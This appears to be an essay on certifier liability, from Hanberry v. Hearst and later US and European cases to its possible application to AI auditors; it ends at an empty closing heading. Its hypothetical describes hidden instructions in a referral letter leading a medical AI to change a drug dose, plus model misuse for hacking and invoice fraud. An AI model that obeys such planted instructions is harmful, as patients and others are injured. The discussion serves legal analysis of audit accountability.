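# Hanberry v. Hearst and the liability of certifiers as a model for AI auditors

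## The 1969 decision in Hanberry v. Hearst

A certifier is a third party that examines a product, system or organization it did not make and vouches for it to others. Testing laboratories, auditors and magazines with seals of approval all do this, often for a fee from the company whose product they examine. If the certifier is wrong and someone gets hurt, that person may want to sue the certifier as well as the maker. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed such a suit to go forward against Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, without deciding whether Hearst had been careless or owed anyone money. The court's reasoning bears on whether people harmed by an AI system could sue an outside auditor that had vouched for it.

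### The shoes and the complaint

According to her complaint, as the California Court of Appeal summarized it, Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes on March 30, 1966, at a store owned by Akron. Victor B. Handal & Bros. had imported them. She wore them the same day, slipped and fell on her vinyl kitchen floor, and was severely injured. She blamed the shoes, alleging that they had too little friction on vinyl and some other common floor coverings and that she had not known this.

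The shoes and their box carried the "Good Housekeeping Consumers' Guaranty Seal", with Hearst's consent. The seal guaranteed a replacement or refund if the product or its performance was defective. In the magazine, Hearst also told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones". Hanberry said that she often read the magazine and took the seal to mean that Hearst had tested the shoes and found them safe. She said she bought them because of an advertisement she had seen, either in the magazine or in a newspaper notice from Handal that repeated the endorsement. Hearst had taken money for the advertising and the use of its seal, but by her account it had either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

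### How the seal worked

The seal once stood for testing as well as a refund. *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* (Strach and Russell, 2003) reports that the magazine opened an "Experiment Station" in 1900 and began testing household goods in 1902, for a fee from the makers. Soon it accepted advertising only for goods that had passed, and it backed them with a money-back promise to subscribers known as the Ironclad Contract. The seal followed in 1909, with the words "Tested and Approved by the Good Housekeeping Institute". In those years a product could earn the seal without being advertised in the magazine. Because of the testing rule, the publisher reportedly turned away $196,000 of $240,000 in advertising in the Institute's first year.

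Hearst bought the magazine in 1911. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, filed a complaint over the magazine's guarantees and exaggerated claims in its advertisements. After hearings that produced more than eight thousand pages of testimony, the Commission ordered Hearst in 1941 to state the limits of its guarantee clearly. Hearst took "tested and approved" off the seal and put a promise of replacement or refund in its place. From then on only products advertised in the magazine could get the seal, though advertisers could now print it in their ads. The seal's wording changed again in 1962, to the version in Hanberry's complaint.

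Shoppers seem not to have noticed how much the seal's promise had shrunk. A 1975 study in Delaware found that 98 percent of consumers recognized the seal, more than recognized the mark of Underwriters' Laboratory, and Strach and Russell conclude that the public still believed it offered more backing than it did. So when Hanberry bought her shoes, much of the seal's appeal came from an old reputation for testing, while its wording promised her little more than a replacement pair. Much of the case concerned whether the law would hold Hearst responsible for what that reputation led shoppers to expect or only for what the wording promised.

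### Negligence, privity and the demurrer

Hanberry's main claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that harms someone who relies on it. A person who causes harm through carelessness is liable for negligence only if they owed the injured person a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward them. Justice Mosk treated this requirement as elementary in his dissent in the Supreme Court of California's *Connor v. Great Western Sav. & Loan Assn* (1968).

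Hearst had no contract with Hanberry, so the two were not in what lawyers call "privity". In the nineteenth century, courts generally held that someone who performed a contract carelessly was liable only to the other party to it. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), Chief Justice Gibson of the Supreme Court of California described how courts had dropped that rule for makers of things that endanger life, such as ladders and cars, and then in some cases where the plaintiff had lost only money. In one of his examples, a seller of beans hired a public weigher, who carelessly certified the wrong weight. The buyer relied on the certificate and overpaid, and a New York court held the weigher liable to the buyer.

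Hearst responded to Hanberry's complaint with a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge rules on a demurrer without hearing evidence. The trial judge in Orange County sided with Hearst, refused Hanberry another chance to amend and dismissed her claims against the company. The appeal judges therefore had to decide whether Hanberry would have a legal claim if Hearst had not tested the shoes, not whether it had tested them.

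### Why the judges recognized a duty

Justice Ault, writing for the California Court of Appeal, openly said that public policy mattered more to him than whether the claim fit neatly into an existing legal category. He began by noting that Hearst sold its approval as well as advertising space, and let manufacturers and shops use the seal on their goods and in advertisements elsewhere. Because the seal persuaded shoppers to buy, this arrangement made the magazine more attractive to advertisers.

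Ault then found that the seal implied to shoppers that Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the product independently, with some expertise, and had found it satisfactory. The old reputation still mattered here, even though Hearst had dropped the word "tested" a quarter of a century earlier. Since the whole purpose of the seal was to induce purchases, Hearst could foresee that some buyers would rely on it, sometimes more than on anything the maker or the shop told them. Because Hearst had in effect "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes, it had to use ordinary care in issuing the seal.

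The lack of a contract did not defeat this duty, because the Supreme Court of California had already decided when a duty can exist without one. In *Biakanja*, a notary drew up a will but failed to have it properly witnessed, so the intended heir received one-eighth of the estate instead of all of it. The court weighed six factors and held the notary liable. Ten months before *Hanberry*, it applied the same factors in *Connor*, where a savings and loan company had financed a housing tract whose foundations cracked on adobe soil. Ault quoted the factors and held that Hanberry had pleaded enough to satisfy them, but did not apply them one at a time. The last column below matches them to her allegations.

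| Factor | The notary and the will | The lender and the cracked homes | Hearst and the shoes, as pleaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the transaction was meant to affect the plaintiff | Its whole aim was to pass the estate to her | The lender's plan depended on people buying the homes | The seal existed to make shoppers buy |
| Foreseeability of harm | The will itself showed who would lose if it failed | The developers were inexperienced and short of capital | Buyers would trust the seal and wear the shoes |
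| Certainty of injury | She lost seven-eighths of the estate | The homes had visible damage | She fell and suffered severe injuries |
| Closeness of conduct to injury | Faulty witnessing made the will invalid | The lender could have withheld money until someone corrected the plans | She bought the shoes because of the seal |
| Moral blame | He practiced law without a license | The lender neglected defects that buyers could not judge | Hearst took payment and tested carelessly or not at all |
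| Preventing future harm | Immunity would have protected illegal practice | Liability discourages misconduct in an established industry | Liability gives a certifier a reason to test |

Hanberry's case fits most rows well and the fourth less well. The lender in *Connor* had inspectors on the site every week and could stop paying for bad work, whereas Hanberry's complaint did not allege that Hearst had any say in how the shoes were made. Hearst could only withhold the seal. (Mosk thought the lender's control was mythical too, since it amounted to a power to refuse a loan.) *Connor* also shows that the factors can count against a plaintiff. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to investors who held second mortgages on the same homes, partly because they could protect themselves. Home buyers had to trust that the builder was competent, and a shopper looking at the sole of a new shoe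 is in much the same position.

### The rule in Section 311

Ault defined the duty using the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers. Courts often adopt the Restatement's rules, although it is not a statute. Under Section 311, a person who carelessly gives someone false information is liable for physical harm that results when the recipient acts in reasonable reliance on it. The person can be careless in checking the facts or in communicating them.

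Under the rule, a speaker can be liable to the person who relied on the statement and to third persons whom the speaker should expect that person's action to endanger. A sister who borrowed Hanberry's shoes and fell might therefore have had a claim even if she had never seen the seal. The harm must be physical, however, so a plaintiff who complained only that a certificate of humanely raised poultry was false could not use the rule, according to the law firm Severson.

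The Supreme Court of California later cited *Hanberry* when it applied Section 311 itself in *Garcia v. Superior Court (State of California)* (1990). A parole officer had told a woman that her violent former partner would not come looking for her, and the man kidnapped and killed her. The majority held that the officer had no duty to tell her anything, but that once he chose to speak about her safety, he had to take reasonable care. The majority relied on the official commentary to Section 311, which places the duty on anyone who gives out information while pursuing their own interests and should realize that someone's safety may depend on its accuracy. A publisher that licenses a safety-relevant seal for money easily fits that description.

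The judges in *Garcia* disagreed about reliance. The majority held that the plaintiff must plead it, and gave the victim's children leave to amend their complaint because they had not alleged that she believed the officer. Mosk, dissenting again, thought that careless words leading to physical injury were ordinary negligence, and that a listener's unreasonable trust should count, if at all, only as the listener's own fault. Hanberry's complaint would have passed either test, since she had alleged that she saw the endorsement and bought the shoes because of it. Under the majority's rule, a buyer who never noticed the seal would find it much harder to bring a claim.

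### Hearst's defenses

Hearst argued that it had promised only a refund or a replacement. Ault responded by citing the Supreme Court of California's *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), in which a car dealer's contract limited its obligation to replacing faulty parts. The buyer crashed because of a braking defect, and the court held that the contract did not limit what the dealer owed for his injuries. Ault applied the same reasoning to the seal and concluded that the terms of Hearst's promise did not cap its liability for injuries caused by careless misrepresentation.

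Hearst next argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, and so could not be a false statement of fact. This might have worked for a shop assistant, but Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested third party with superior knowledge of the product. Ault held that in that position it could be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact. He also thought it odd for Hearst to deny that anyone would buy shoes because of a seal designed to make people buy them. His answer about opinions is probably the most important of the three for certifiers, because most certificates express an expert's judgment that something is good enough.

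Hearst argued last that everybody knows new soles are slippery. Ault conceded that this "may well have merit" and cited the California Court of Appeal's *Bennett v. International Shoe Co.*, a suit by a doctor who blamed a fall on the smooth, glossy soles of his new Florsheims. But Ault could not decide from a complaint how slippery is too slippery, or whether a buyer should have expected it, because those were questions of fact. At trial this could have been Hearst's best defense, because the shoes may not have been defective if their slipperiness was ordinary and obvious.

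### Why Hearst escaped strict liability

Hanberry also wanted to proceed without proving carelessness. One route was warranty, a seller's promise about the quality of goods, either express or implied by law. The other was strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The Supreme Court of California had adopted strict liability for manufacturers in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck its owner on the forehead. The purpose was to put the cost of such injuries on the companies that market defective products, since the injured are powerless to protect themselves. *Vandermark* extended the rule to retailers a year later, on the ground that they are an integral part of the business of producing and marketing goods.

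Ault refused to extend either theory to Hearst because he had found no authority for applying them to anyone not involved in making or supplying products. He also reasoned that the seal implied, at most, that Hearst had tested samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. Hearst never claimed to have examined the pair that Hanberry bought. Under strict liability it would have had to pay even if the design was sound and only one pair was badly made, and Ault thought the companies that make and supply the goods should bear that risk.

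The argument from samples is persuasive for one-off flaws, but it doesn't justify rejecting strict liability altogether. Hanberry alleged bad design as well as bad manufacture, and a bad design would be present in every sample Hearst might have tested. The court could have answered the objection by limiting strict liability to design defects. The ruling is also in some tension with *Vandermark*, since Ault had just described Hearst as voluntarily involved in the marketing process. Under the ruling, those who vouch for a product are liable only for negligence, while those who supply it can be strictly liable.

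### The result

The California Court of Appeal revived Hanberry's second and eighth causes of action, both for negligent misrepresentation. It upheld the dismissal of the seventh, for warranty, and the third, which alleged that Hearst had conspired with the other companies to sell the shoes through false representations. Hanberry had mentioned the conspiracy claim on appeal but not argued it. Akron and Handal had answered the complaint separately and took no part in the appeal. To win against Hearst, Hanberry still had to prove that the shoes were defective, that Hearst had been careless in approving them, that she had reasonably relied on the seal, and that this reliance led to her fall.

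There is no reported decision on what happened after the case went back to Orange County. But Strach and Russell, citing a 1982 book on American magazines, say that the Good Housekeeping Institute never lost a consumer's lawsuit between 1941 and 1975. If that is right, Hanberry did not win a judgment in those years. She may have settled, lost at trial or given up.

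## Later rulings on when a certifier must pay

Ault's ruling gave later plaintiffs an argument to try against other companies whose names had appeared beside a harmful product. Some of those companies had only sold advertising space. Others had tested the product or written the standard for it, and in several of their cases the judges applied a different Restatement rule, which does not require the victim to have seen a certificate. Plaintiffs who had lost money but had not been injured were much less successful.

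### Publishers that only carry advertisements

Hearst soon had to defend another of its magazines, *Popular Mechanics*, in *Yuhas v. Mudge* (1974), a case before the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court. Two people had bought fireworks through an advertisement in the magazine, and one of them set the fireworks off and injured two children. The children's lawyers argued that the magazine should have tested dangerous products before advertising them because readers saw it as a scientific authority, especially since New Jersey banned the sale of fireworks. The trial judge granted the publishers summary judgment, ruling for them without a trial because the undisputed facts left nothing for a jury to decide.

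The appeal judges agreed. Judge Halpern held that a publisher has no duty to investigate a product unless it guarantees, warrants or endorses it. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", a phrase from a 1931 New York case about accountants. He also cited *Hanberry* as a similar decision. That is a little odd, because Hearst lost the main point there, but the case fits his rule, since Hearst had endorsed the shoes but not the fireworks.

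In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a young subscriber argued before the California Court of Appeal that the magazine had endorsed a product by advertising it. She had developed toxic shock after using Playtex tampons that she saw advertised in *Seventeen*. She said the advertisements looked like articles and sat among features on puberty and menstruation, so immature readers would think the magazine recommended the product. Justice Wallin looked at the advertisements and disagreed: "Even a small child could easily distinguish them from regular copy." The court upheld the dismissal of her claim on a demurrer.

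Wallin also refused to create a new duty to investigate advertised products. He thought magazines would need huge testing staffs, and that many would close or raise their prices beyond the average reader's means. He added that the First Amendment gives commercial speech some protection. He described *Hanberry* as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product, but Ault had only let the claim go forward. After these two cases, a publisher can be liable only if it vouches for the product. Having a respected name and running a paid advertisement are not enough, even together.

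### Testing bodies and Section 324A

A testing laboratory vouches for products, but the people they injure have often never heard of it. That was roughly the situation in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware decided in 1967, two years before *Hanberry*. Allen Hempstead worked at an apartment complex in Virginia. In January 1963, he was helping to put out a fire when an extinguisher exploded in a co-worker's hands and injured Hempstead. Its label carried the name of Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit testing company, and the word "Inspected". Hempstead sued the company, alleging that it had carelessly approved a dangerous design.

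Underwriters' asked for summary judgment because it had no contract with Hempstead and had neither made nor sold the extinguisher. It also said it only checked whether products met its standards and did not approve their designs. Judge Steel thought this was "straining at words", since listing a product amounted to approving its design. He found no earlier decision on the liability of a testing company, so he turned to Section 324A of the Restatement and predicted that Virginia's courts would follow it.

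Section 324A covers anyone who performs a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If the provider is careless and physical harm results, the third person can recover by any of three routes:

- (a) the carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- (b) the provider had taken over a duty that the party it was serving owed to the third person;
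- (c) the harm happened because the party it was serving, or the third person, relied on the service.

Section 311 always requires reliance, but among these routes only (c) involves it, and even then the person who relied need not be the victim. Hempstead did not have to show that he had read or trusted the label.

Steel used route (a). He compared the danger Hempstead faced with the danger he would have faced if Underwriters' had done its work carefully, and by that measure almost any careless approval increases the risk. A plaintiff would have to show more if the judge instead compared it with the danger he would have faced with no test at all. Hempstead might have met even that standard, because the county's fire code let the official who specified extinguishers accept any listed model as suitable. Steel refused summary judgment, so the case would have to go to trial, where Underwriters'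 could still argue that it had been careful or that the manufacturer's bad brazing had caused the explosion.

### The plumbing association

The most detailed use of Section 324A against a certifier came in the California Court of Appeal's *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group, Inc.* (1994). The defendant was a nonprofit association controlled by public plumbing officials. It wrote a plumbing code, listed the products that met it and let manufacturers stamp those products with its mark. Almost every public authority had adopted the code, and nobody would buy unlisted pipe because building inspectors would not accept it.

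In September 1984 an internal memo at the association reported an allegation that a manufacturer called Centaur was using reprocessed plastic, which the code forbade. An inspection the following March confirmed this. In May 1985 the association suspended the use of its mark for 30 days on pipe that had failed its tests, but that month it also renewed Centaur's listing for a year. It delisted the pipe in November, but only because Centaur had not paid its inspection fees. Meanwhile a plumbing firm had bought Centaur pipe for a 384-unit apartment complex in Sacramento. According to the owners, the pipe soon deteriorated and caused substantial property damage.

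The trial judge granted the association summary judgment, partly because it was a nonprofit doing something close to government work. Justice Blease reversed, reasoning that careful inspectors would have removed the pipe from the market, so the association's carelessness increased the risk. Local building officials had relied on the listing, and the association had arguably taken over a duty that those officials owed to consumers. The owners did not need to show a bodily injury, because Section 324A also protects a person's "things."

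Unlike Hearst, the plumbing association could keep a product off the market by withholding its mark, and its director compared delisting to a death penalty. That power makes it much easier to prove that a careless listing caused the damage.

The association warned that liability would force it to stop certifying products, which would let dishonest manufacturers return. Blease called its claim that it could not afford to guarantee every pipe "vastly overblown", because the law required only reasonable care in its own work. It could also pass the cost on to manufacturers, whom it already charged for listings ($522.50 a year for this kind of pipe). He relied partly on the association's failure to produce figures on its finances or the price of insurance, so a certifier with good evidence on those points might do better. The association's carelessness was only assumed for the motion, and the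 owners still had to prove it.

### The blood bank association

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict that required an accrediting body to pay. William Snyder had heart surgery in August 1984 and contracted HIV from transfused platelets supplied by a local blood center. The association wrote standards for blood banks, inspected its members every year and accredited those that complied, but it did not handle the blood. The center's director called the standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". The jury put the damages at $1,350,000 and the association's share at 30 percent, or $405,000.

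This jury faulted the association's recommendations, whereas the plaintiffs in the earlier cases complained that a certifier had examined a product badly. No direct test for HIV was available until 1985, but the jury found the association negligent for not recommending a "surrogate" test for an antibody to hepatitis B, which people infected with HIV often had. In December 1982 one of the association's doctors had written in an internal memo that his best guess was that AIDS was caused by an infectious agent that blood could spread. A month later the association joined other blood organizations in calling the possibility that blood spread AIDS "still unproven".

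Justice Pollock based the duty on several facts, including the severity and foreseeability of the risk. Patients could not check donated blood, and the association had sought responsibility for the blood's safety and invited people to rely on its advice. The association also had power over its members. New Jersey accepted its inspection reports in place of the state's own when renewing licenses, so a blood bank that failed inspection could lose the right to operate.

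Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, agreed that there was a duty but would have made the association liable only for acting in bad faith. She argued that it was doing a regulator's work and that no government agency had recommended surrogate testing either. Pollock replied that this would give the association "power without responsibility", since it made its decisions in closed meetings and no law required it to put the public first. But he distinguished the association from private bodies that act under government authority, such as the securities dealers' association that Congress had empowered to discipline its members. Courts had given some of those bodies immunity. A certifier with a formal government mandate might therefore be harder to sue than one that had built its influence on its own.

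The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result about the same association in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), which concerned a child who contracted HIV from a transfusion in December 1984, four months after Snyder's. The judges knew of *Snyder* and analyzed the duty under Section 324A. *Bad Blood* (Brown and Baird, 2000) reports that they concluded the association owed the child no duty. Because the two courts disagreed about much the same conduct, it is hard to predict who would win a suit claiming that a standard was too weak if the science was unsettled at the time.

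### Auditors and investors

All these plaintiffs had suffered physical harm to themselves or their property. Someone who has lost only money (a "pure economic loss") usually has to rely on Section 552, which applies to a business or professional that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The supplier is liable only to the person or "limited group of persons" it intends to guide, or knows that its client intends to guide.

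| | Section 311 | Section 324A | Section 552 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Physical | Physical, including property damage | Financial |
| Who can sue | Those who relied, and others whom their actions foreseeably endanger | Third persons whom the service should protect | A limited group that the supplier meant to guide |
| Is reliance necessary? | Yes | On one of three routes | Yes, by the plaintiff |

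The California Supreme Court adopted this limit for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Arthur Young had audited Osborne Computer and given a clean opinion on accounts showing a profit of $69,000 for 1982. It delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion to the company. The investors' expert thought that Osborne had lost more than $3 million. He also found that a senior auditor had spotted $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and suggested warning the board about weak accounting controls, but that the auditor's superiors had not done so. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded them about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

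Chief Justice Lucas, writing for a majority of five to two, reversed the award. He held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Investors and lenders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if they belong to the limited group in Section 552. A plaintiff is in that group if the auditor knew with substantial certainty that the plaintiff, or a particular class including the plaintiff, would rely on the report in a specific transaction or type of transaction. An auditor that commits fraud is liable to anyone it should have foreseen would rely on its report. Some of Osborne's investors might have belonged to the limited group, but the jury had already rejected their negligent misrepresentation claim under instructions that were, if anything, more generous to them.

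Lucas gave three reasons for the limit. First, the client writes the accounts and controls who sees them, so an auditor whose mistake was secondary could end up paying for every investment in a failed company, often as the only defendant with any money left. Second, investors can protect themselves, for instance by commissioning their own audit or negotiating better terms. Third, he doubted that wider liability would improve audits, since auditors might avoid young companies that were likely to fail.

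Lucas's argument about self-protection doesn't apply well to consumers, as he recognized when he contrasted investors with the "presumptively powerless consumer". His doubts that liability improves audits are more general, but he had no data to support them, and he criticized the other side for also lacking data.

Two later cases about credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay, show how a certifier's audience affects its liability. In *Grassi v. Moody's* (2011), a federal court in California rejected a claim over bonds that had become worthless, because the agencies had made their ratings available to the general public and anyone could buy the bonds. In *Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's* (2014), the issuers could sell the investments privately only to two categories of qualified investors. A California appeal court concluded that the pension fund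 that sued could establish that the agencies knew what type of transaction their ratings were meant to influence. A certifier that addresses the whole public is therefore safer from claims for lost money than one that addresses a few dozen institutions, even though its mistakes may lose money for far more people.

### The certified chicken

The California Court of Appeal applied the same limit to a consumer's claims in *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021). The American Humane Association, a nonprofit, certified chicken producers that met its welfare standards and licensed its logo to them for a fee. Carol Leining paid extra for Foster Farms chicken because of the logo. She alleged that the birds lived no better than other chickens raised for food, and that the certification meant nothing.

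She first sued only Foster Farms. The trial judge, John Shepard Wiley, did not want to make her the arbiter of what counts as humane, but he pointed her to *Hanberry*. She amended her complaint to add the association, alleging that it had examined the farms carelessly or not at all. Wiley overruled a demurrer to the claim, then granted both defendants summary judgment on the evidence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reported that he found the association's examination had been independent and reasonable and had involved some expertise. He considered it irrelevant whether the association's standards were "the best". The firm thought the defendants had benefited because the word "humane" is vague, which effectively let the association set its own standard.

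The California Court of Appeal upheld the result without deciding whether the association had been careful. Presiding Justice Rubin held that *Hanberry*, like Section 311, is limited to physical harm. An earlier panel had already rejected a claim by a strict vegan who suffered emotional distress on learning that a tuberculosis test contained animal products. Leining had lost only the extra cost of the chicken, and by the time of the appeal she conceded that *Hanberry* did not cover her.

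She argued instead that she belonged to a limited group under *Bily*, shoppers who care about animal welfare. Rubin compared her to the investors in *Grassi*, who had described themselves as people looking for safe bonds. The logo was on all of Foster Farms' chicken in California and anyone could buy it, which was "the opposite of a limited group". If an ordinary grocery purchase were enough, he wrote, "*Bily* would swallow *Hanberry* whole", because the requirement of physical injury would mean nothing.

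Leining's claims against Foster Farms failed too. Federal law prevents states from adding to its requirements for poultry labels, and a federal agency had approved these labels in advance. Foster Farms had supported its application with the association's certificates. Because the agency's approval protected Foster Farms and the association owed Leining nothing, she could not recover her money from either of them, even if everything she alleged was true.

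### The breast implants in Europe

In Europe the best-known litigation over a certifier's mistakes concerns breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), Elisabeth Schmitt received the implants in Germany in 2008. Two years later French authorities established that the company had been using substandard industrial silicone, and she had her implants removed. The company became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier it had appointed to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland was a "notified body", a private firm that a European government designates to check products under EU law.

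Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what a notified body must do. The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices themselves, but must act if there is evidence that a device may not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explained in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the European court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but left each country to decide whether those people can sue it directly.

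The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In February 2020, in another implant case, it held that the rules on notified bodies protect patients individually, so a body that carelessly breaks them can be liable. It sent that case back to a lower court in Nuremberg.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then reheard the case. In May 2021 it held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, applying the same European rules under which Schmitt's claim had failed in Germany four years earlier.

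## Applying certifier liability to AI auditors

AI auditors have much less to go on than TÜV Rheinland, which had European rules describing its job. Nobody writing about AI appears to have cited *Hanberry* by name, so the comparison rests on the doctrine in the earlier cases. The closest work is *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026), which starts from financial auditors and the breast implant litigation and argues against making AI certifiers strictly liable.

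### What AI auditors do

An AI auditor is an independent body that checks an AI developer's systems, practices or safety claims and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing a system or the company behind it, for example by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. The paper calls for auditors of the most capable systems to have deep access to non-public information, which outside testers seldom got as of January 2026. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test such systems, had at most about 50 and 20 staff respectively, and testers rarely had more than a few weeks with a model.

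An auditor's findings may appear in a private test report, a published evaluation or a certificate. A private report goes to the developer, usually under a confidential contract. The public can't rely on a report it never sees, but the developer may rely on it when deciding to release a model. Under Sections 311 and 324A, the developer's reliance could be enough for a claim if someone is physically hurt.

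A published evaluation describes what the testers did and found, for example that a model refused 97 of 100 requests for malicious software. Readers must decide whether 97 is good enough, whereas a certifier decides for them by declaring that the system meets some standard. A certificate is the closest of the three to the Good Housekeeping seal, and Ault's ruling that a disinterested expert can be liable for a careless opinion fits it well.

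Evaluators who publish findings without endorsing anything are safer, since the judges in *Yuhas* made a publisher's duty to investigate depend on endorsement, but they could still be liable. If the testers miscounted and the model refused only 60 requests, they gave out false information about a danger, which is what Section 311 covers. If the figure was right and a buyer read too much into it, there is no false statement to sue over. A developer could make the findings look like an endorsement by advertising that a respected laboratory had tested its model. Hearst consented to the use of its seal, so an evaluator that objected to such advertising would be in a much better position than Hearst was.

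### One careless certificate and three claimants

Suppose a developer pays an auditor to test a new model, and the auditor publishes a certificate describing it as "safe against misuse". But the auditor carelessly skipped a test that its own protocol called for, in which attackers hide instructions in documents that the model reads.

A hospital reads the certificate and buys the model to help manage prescriptions. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, the model changes a dose, and a patient is badly injured. The patient has the best claim of the three. Section 311 protects people whom the hospital's reliance foreseeably endangers, so the patient doesn't need to have heard of the certificate. The hospital's reliance must have been reasonable, though, and a court might think a general certificate about misuse didn't justify letting a model handle prescriptions.

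Section 324A fits the patient's claim less well. Its reliance route requires that the auditor's client or the injured person relied on the service, and the hospital is neither. But Blease gave weight to the reliance of building officials in the plumbing case, so a court might extend the rule to cover the hospital's reliance.

This claim may matter a lot to the patient, because the certificate could also protect the hospital. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help companies that adopt AI show that they took reasonable care. If so, the certificate that persuaded the hospital to buy the model might also defeat the patient's claim against the hospital. Something similar happened to Leining in her claims against Foster Farms.

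Another attacker uses the model to break into a city's traffic lights, and a car hits a pedestrian who has never heard of the auditor. Her claim depends on what the developer would have done without the certificate. If the developer would have held the model back, she can argue that it relied on the auditor and that the release endangered her. If it would have released the model anyway, she can argue only that the auditor increased the risk. The auditor did increase the risk compared with a careful audit, the measure Steel used in *Hempstead*, but probably not compared with no audit at all. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so the possibility that the developer would have released the model anyway is a serious problem for her. A law requiring certification before release would strengthen her case by giving the auditor the sort of power over the market that the plumbing association had.

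The auditor would respond to both of them by blaming the attacker. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts now tend to let a third party's misuse bar liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. An auditor that certified a model against misuse can hardly call misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers on policy grounds even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states could also differ in how they treat AI.

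The third claimant is a trading company that bought the model after reading the certificate. An attacker tricked the model into paying $3 million in false invoices. Nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so the company must rely on Section 552 and belong to the limited group that the California Supreme Court required in *Bily*. A certificate on a public website is meant for anyone, like the logo on Foster Farms' chicken, so the company would probably lose. It would have a better chance if the auditor had sent its report to a dozen named buyers who were deciding whether to license the model.

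Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. But his proposal concerns developers and would not obviously help the trading company in a claim against the auditor. Under current law, a certifier that promises the public a model is safe against misuse faces little risk of liability to victims of fraud.

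### Where the comparison strains

Hearst could have learned something about every pair of shoes by testing a few. An AI auditor has one advantage, since identical copies of a model have no one-off manufacturing flaws. But developers keep changing the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says small updates come nearly once a week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and report that overloaded providers sometimes swap in weaker models without telling the testers.

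If the hospital was using a later version of the model, the auditor could say that its certificate was true of the version it tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor that left an undated certificate on its website would have a weaker defense, particularly if it knew the model had changed.

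Limited access is another difficulty. In January 2026 outside testers could usually send a model questions and read its answers, but they rarely if ever saw its training data or internal workings. Langenbucher expects the public to read any certificate as a broad endorsement, even when the auditor examined only one issue, such as bias or robustness. Limited access is a good reason not to blame an auditor for missing a flaw it had no means of finding. It is a much weaker excuse for issuing a certificate that says "safe against misuse" without mentioning the limits, because the auditor chose the wording.

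A negligence claim also needs a benchmark for reasonable care, and AI auditing barely has one. Langenbucher notes that terms like "fairness" and "explainability" lack the settled meaning that "materiality" has for accountants. Farley and Lansang's *AI Auditing* (2025) finds no universally accepted standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5 percent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66 percent of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals.

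Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Without such standards, each side would hire experts to argue about whether, say, 200 hours of attempted attacks were enough, and the outcome would be hard to predict. The problem is smaller in flagrant cases. The auditor in the example broke its own protocol, and Hanberry alleged that Hearst might have done no testing at all. But judging auditors by their own protocols gives them a reason to write undemanding ones, much as the American Humane Association benefited from setting its own standard for "humane".

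Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The pedestrian would have to show that her attacker used this model, that a careful audit would have exposed the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Even then, the auditor could argue that the attacker would have used a competitor's model instead. The patient has an easier task, because the hospital knows which model it bought and may have records of what the model did.

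### Fees and damages

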